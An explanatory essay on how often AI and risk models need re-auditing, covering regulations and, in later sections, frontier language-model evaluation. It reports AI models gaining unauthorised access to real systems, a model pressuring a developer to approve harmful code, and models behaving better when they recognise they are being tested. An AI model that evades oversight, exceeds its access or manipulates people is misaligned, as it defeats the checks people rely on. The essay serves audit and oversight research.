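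In a presentation that sets no new rules, the regulator says it considers the current monitoring of machine-learning models too infrequent and warns that six months may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. It suggests numerical triggers for revalidation, approved fallback models and, in extreme cases, a switch to turn the model off. It also attributes performance degradation to poor testing during development, which is at best half right. Better testing can expose a model that was never suited to its users, but it can't show how conditions will change after deployment, such as how much safer heart surgery became between 1999 and 2011.

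### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device in a particular form, so a manufacturer that significantly changes a model may need a new authorisation. This protects patients from untested changes but delays repairs to models that have drifted.

Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer could get permission to adjust a model's intercept whenever the O/E ratio falls outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, as long as the adjusted model passes specified tests on new patients. It could then release the change without another submission. A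 change that fails the tests or goes beyond the plan doesn't qualify.

These plans are optional, and they cover changes to a device rather than changes in the world around it. A manufacturer that does not plan to change its model does not need one. It must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to its device, but these reports are poorly suited to detecting drift. For example, EuroSCORE's overprediction grew by 7% a year, but no single operation would have looked like a malfunction.

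On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, what should trigger further review, and how to respond to a decline. The request created no new duties. FDA rules don't cover many of the models in hospitals, since a hospital can build a model for its own patients without selling it as a device.

### Article 72 of the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to a general duty to look for drift. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include most software for scoring borrowers, screening job applicants and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, as well as many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life and checking that the system still complies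 with the Act. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous.

The Act sets no testing interval and no minimum accuracy. Monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks, so a provider could satisfy Article 72 with monthly or yearly tests if it justified them in its plan. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, and must correct, withdraw or disable a system that no longer complies. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment are exempt, as they are under the FDA's plans.

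The provider must analyse a model's outcomes, but the lender or hospital using the model has the outcome data. A provider that doesn't receive this data can monitor only inputs and scores, and will miss some kinds of drift.

None of these duties applies to most high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as lending and hiring, and a year later for regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

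### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, sets a fixed date. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

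impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not violate it, although other laws forbid discrimination.

This calculation does not require data on job performance. An audit can therefore be complete and on time without showing whether the tool still works. If a hiring model decayed until it chose candidates at random, its selection rates would become nearly equal across groups and its impact ratios would improve.

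Compliance also seems to be poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

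Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further, requiring organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as lending and hiring, to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Lawmakers delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The replacement relies on notices, explanations and human review of individual decisions instead of yearly assessments. The European and Colorado timetables have both changed already, so anyone planning around them should check the current text.

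### Fixed dates or judgement

When audits are due at fixed intervals, an outsider can tell if an organisation has missed one. Fixed intervals also produce results for the same period at every organisation, so a regulator can see whether one bank's model is failing or all of them are. The audits take place even if nobody suspects a problem. The 2011 guidance warned that users seldom challenge a model when its results benefit them. A subprime lender whose model predicted too few defaults could sell more loans, so it had little reason to put that model in the tier with the most checks.

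The argument for risk-based intervals is that yearly checks are too frequent for some models and too infrequent for others. A small bank with 30 defaults a year has only about a 17% chance of detecting a 20% error in its O/E ratio from one year's loans, so a full annual validation can cost a lot and reveal little about calibration. Two of Kopanitsa's hospital systems lost much of their calibration within months. A legal maximum of one year can also become the normal interval, as it did for the banks the OCC described, and staff then spend their time producing documents for harmless models.

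But the evidence on risk-based rules is not encouraging either. British firms could set check intervals and performance limits to suit each model, but they generally left out the numbers. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether a check is late or a model has failed.

The two approaches also work better together. The 2011 guidance combined a light yearly review with a full validation at an interval the bank chose, and much of the burden the OCC later complained about came from treating the yearly review as a full validation. A regulator could restore the distinction by setting a deadline for a brief review and requiring each organisation to write down, before launch, how often it will do a full check, its limits for accuracy and what it will do if the model breaches them. Small banks could still validate rarely, but they would have to give a reason that an outsider could test against the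 model's record. New York's experience suggests that such a rule would need to cover outcomes as well as selection rates, and that the agency enforcing it would have to be willing to look for missing reports.

The table sets out the regimes as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime and status | Who checks | What they measure | How often | What triggers an extra check | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
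| US banks, SR 11-7 (2011, replaced in April 2026) | Bank staff or outsiders with no stake in the model | Design, inputs, overrides, predictions against outcomes | Review at least yearly; full validation at an interval the bank fixes | Material change to the model, or signs of poor performance | Adjust, recalibrate or rebuild, with independent review |
| US banks, SR 26-2 (current, not enforceable in itself) | Objective experts chosen by the bank | Design, performance, predictions against outcomes | The bank decides | The bank decides; a new use may need more analysis | The bank considers adjustment, recalibration or rebuilding |
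| UK banks, SS1/23 (current) | Independent validators; owners, users or developers may monitor | Performance against limits approved by the board | Depends on the model's tier | Material change, or a breach of the firm's limits | Root-cause analysis, then adjustment, restriction or rebuilding |
| FDA change control plans (current, optional) | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | Tests named in the plan | No general interval | A planned change | The change can't go ahead under the plan |
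| EU AI Act, Article 72 (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Provider, with information from users | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life; the provider's plan sets the details | Serious incident or substantial modification | Correct, withdraw or disable the system |
| New York City, Local Law 144 (current) | Independent auditor | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Within the year before use | None specified | No minimum ratio; fines for using a tool without an audit or notice |
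| Colorado (2024 law replaced; new law due in January 2027) | Organisation using the system | Individual decisions that people challenge | No periodic assessment | A person's request after an adverse decision | Correction of data or human review |

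## Auditing general-purpose AI systems that keep changing

US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance partly because it changes so quickly. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it for anything from translation to running software. Unlike a sepsis score, it has no single job or outcome to check, and its provider may replace it within months. An audit of a language model can go out of date in four ways, some much more like the drift of a risk model than others.

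| What changes | Closest case among risk models | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| The world moves past the training data | Concept shift in a frozen model | A search tool can supply newer facts |
| The provider changes the model or the software that runs it | A vendor's new version, or a broken data feed | Users may not know, and often can't keep the old version |
| Users add tools or new uses | Vanderbilt's extension of its suicide model to more patients | New tools make new kinds of failure possible |
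| The tests lose their value | No close parallel | The model may be unchanged, or better than before |

### Questions newer than the model

If a provider leaves a language model alone, the world moves past its training data, much as cardiac surgery moved past EuroSCORE. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured this partly by how well models predict new text. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the measure is

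bits per character = −Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / number of characters

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. A lower figure means better prediction.

The figure tended to rise over time on BBC news, meaning that prediction got worse, but it stayed roughly flat on new Wikipedia articles. The difference seems to come from the articles' subjects. In a sample, 92% of the BBC texts covered recent matters, while 98% of the Wikipedia texts covered history. A test made of newly published documents can therefore contain very little new information.

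Prediction on research papers suddenly improved around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people had begun to write more like chatbots. If so, the models had changed the data researchers were using to test them.

The same study also asked models about events, such as the range a president's approval rating would fall into on a given date. Accuracy declined for events after a model's release. Within the Claude, Gemini and GPT series, newer versions were stronger but declined faster. Models can answer questions about past events from memory but have to forecast later ones. The two periods therefore test different abilities, and the faster decline doesn't show that stronger models age worse. Suppose a weak model scores 50% on past events and 40% on later ones, while a strong model scores 80% and 55%. The strong model has fallen 25 points and the weak one 10, but the strong model is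 more accurate in both periods.

*Temporal Generalization* makes a cleaner comparison because it tests an old model and an updated one on the same news text. The old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 30% higher, equivalent to about 0.38 extra bits per token. The researchers also tried blending earlier versions of a model, or extrapolating from them, to anticipate future changes, but no method consistently beat using the latest version. Their models had at most 770 million parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to far larger commercial systems.

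This ageing is close to ordinary drift, and an auditor can summarise it with the temporal degradation score. Search tools reduce the ageing because the model can look up recent events that weren't in its training data. But the auditor then has to test the model together with the search engine, which also changes over time.

### Changes made by the provider

In March 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime. In June it labelled only 2.4% correctly. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes this study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, along with an objection from Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton. Kapoor thought that GPT-4 had probably never been good at recognising primes, and that only its default answer had changed, from yes to no.

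Every number in the test was prime, so the results are as consistent with Kapoor's explanation as with a real loss of ability. A model that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time in one month and 2.4% in a later one, regardless of whether the number is prime, would score 50% in both months on an equal mix of primes and other numbers. The equivalent in a risk model would be a change in the average predicted risk, while the ranking of cases stayed no better than chance.

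The researchers later published results for a mixed set of numbers, on which accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The March version had therefore done better than chance, so Kapoor's explanation can't fully account for the drop. But the June version was also less likely to follow the prompt's instruction to work step by step, so it may have kept an ability that the old prompt no longer brought out.

How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the audit. The June version also added accurate descriptions to its code, which could break a product that ran the code directly. For the company selling that product, the change in behaviour was a failure, even if GPT-4 could program as well as before. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to measure ability, and one unsuccessful prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

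A provider can also change a model's answers without changing the model itself. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three software faults had lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in early August, and 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month, after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers. The other two disrupted the software's choice of the next token, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

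Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. An outside audit could easily have missed it too. At the initial rate, about four in 500 test requests would have been affected. The errors also clustered, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. An auditor's account could have worked perfectly while another customer's kept failing. Such a fault is much more like a hospital's broken data feed than like ageing. The operator has to monitor for it continuously, and the auditor can check whether that monitoring would catch a planted fault.

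Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. Testing the model alone, however often, would not have revealed the gap.

### New tools and new uses

A language model that only writes text can give bad advice, but the same model can do damage directly if a company lets it send emails, run programs or spend money. Access also mattered in four security tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, where the same actions would have looked like a successful exercise, but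 a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

Vanderbilt's suicide model is only partly comparable, because an auditor could still test it on the original kind of patient. When an AI system gains a new tool, the auditor has no such baseline for the failures that the tool makes possible. The auditor should therefore list the tools, permissions and safeguards that the tests covered. If the operator adds anything important that isn't on the list, the old result doesn't cover the new system, even if the model is the same and the next audit isn't due for months.

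### When the tests lose their value

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Suppose a new model has four times the old one's odds of solving any given task. Its score might rise from 10% to 31% on a hard test, but only from 95% to 98.7% on an easy one. With 100 tasks in each test, the margin of error is about 11 points for the gain on the hard test and 5 points for the gain on the easy one, so only the hard test would reveal the improvement.

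This matters most when an auditor wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks. METR still judged, from all the available evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated. According to ai.rud.is, the company still rated that risk "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

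An auditor of a risk model looks for a decline on a test that stays informative. A general-purpose system instead improves until the test can no longer measure its progress, so auditing more often doesn't help unless someone has written harder tasks in the meantime.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of tests, then

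observed rate of bad behaviour = (1 − r) × true rate

Suppose the true rate stays at 10 in 1,000 while r rises from 50% to 90%. The observed rate then falls from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the new model looks five times as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Researchers already disagree about such results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model pressured a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. METR (2026) had warned in March that such awareness might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether models act as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),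 published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A risk model such as a mortality score gives the same answer whether or not it is being audited, although its operator can still game the audit. A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, so a good result is strong evidence only if the auditor can also show that the model would have behaved the same way outside the test.

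### How quickly METR's reviews went out of date

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and put less weight on safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

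A conclusion that depends on a system's limited ability stops holding as that ability grows. The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the period it describes. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, three months bring about as much progress as six months did in the earlier period.

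The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index of many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Some of the benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes recent progress harder to measure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Even if the estimate is right, a model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to its performance on well-specified tasks.

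Even so, the range is useful for planning. If six months was once a sensible gap between audits, the same amount of progress now takes 4.6 months at a speed-up of 1.3, three months at 2, and two months at 3. Even these gaps could soon be too long, because Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Audits triggered by a new model, wider access or a new use don't need a forecast of speed, because they take place when the old evidence stops applying.

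The first serious use of a model inside the company is a better trigger for an audit than public release, which often comes too late because developers use new models internally first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration was much clearer in unreleased models.

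There is also a case for keeping scheduled audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one four-week period. METR considers such periodic, company-wide assessments much more promising for misalignment than checks on a single model at its release. They can also detect a change in permissions or monitoring that nobody thought worth announcing. But they take time, and the report's evidence was on average about two and a half months old when it came out on 19 May.

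Evidence gathered after a model's release can also strengthen an earlier conclusion about it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, because tests and experience since the release suggested that the model could not do such research in the most important fields. A model that stays unchanged can build up this kind of record, but its replacement starts without one, and the old record helps only if the two models are similar.

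When measured progress triggers an audit, somebody independent needs to do the measuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so a cautious developer would call in the auditor once the plausible range includes the threshold.

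A newer arrangement may shorten the delays. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Evaluators with this access can notice a new model or permission without waiting for the company's next report, but they may also find it harder to stay independent of people they work with every day.

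### Review intervals for frontier developers

Rules for the most advanced models already combine dates with triggers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, covers large developers of frontier models, which are trained with the most computing power. Developers have also written their own policies, some of which use "effective compute", the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

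| Rule or policy | Regular check | What else calls for a check |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safety framework every 12 months; report on the developer's most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | Grounds to think the last assessment no longer holds, such as further training or new tools |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework every year; summary of risks from internal use every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified frontier model |
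| Anthropic, October 2024 policy | After six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements | A fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic, February 2026 policy | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 framework | After three months of progress in fine-tuning | A sixfold rise in effective compute |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | No fixed interval for testing a model | A new frontier model, or a major change in how people can use an existing one |

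Most of these are deadlines for a company to review itself. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. The EU code also calls for outside evaluators, but allows exceptions. Anthropic published its two 2026 risk reports in February and August, an interval at the long end of the range it set for itself. The outside review of the misalignment section came two months after the second report.

The regular dates usefully limit how long a developer can go without a check, but more now changes between them. If METR's estimate is right, a yearly review of Anthropic's safety framework now covers about two years of progress at the earlier pace. A trigger based only on training compute would not have caught this, because METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. The EU code's list of triggers is the most useful of these because it includes new tools as well as new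 models, but it still relies on the developer to notice a change and admit that it matters.

### Failures too rare to count

Many methods for auditing risk models also work for a language model's ordinary mistakes. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' records can have doctors check 300 random summaries a month, plot the error rate and track excess errors with a cumulative sum. The doctors can judge a summary the same day, so there is hardly any label delay, which makes these mistakes easier to audit than most credit scores. A popular chatbot also makes more countable mistakes in a day than a small surgical unit has deaths in ten years, which gives its auditor more data.

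The analogy is much weaker for catastrophes. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n

A million runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million. At that rate, customers making 100 million runs a year could see 300 failures. The auditor also has to restart the count when the provider replaces the model, unless the auditor assumes that the new model behaves like the old one.

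Even when serious incidents occur, it is hard to estimate their rate. Anthropic first found three of the four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in total, or one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, and neither applies to ordinary customers, because all four incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The first scan also missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

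Four events are also too few to reveal a trend, because they are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about one to ten. The formula for the cheapest audit interval needs a failure rate and a cost of harm, but nobody can credibly estimate either for a catastrophe, and an audit afterwards couldn't undo the damage.

Part of the analogy still holds if an auditor counts milder events, such as attempts to use a password without permission. These may be common enough to chart, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to audit early. But nobody knows how many unauthorised logins correspond to one catastrophe, whereas hospitals know roughly how many patients with a given score die. The number of logins per catastrophe could also change with every model. Another limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

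Cotra (2026) goes further, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to verify, and outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. This is a fair criticism of audits that end in a single rating of "low", but it applies less to narrower claims, such as those about whether a model had internet access, whether a filter was running or whether the assigned staff read its alerts. An auditor can check these claims today and again next month, and if any turns out to be false, that is a reason to reopen the larger judgement before its next scheduled review.
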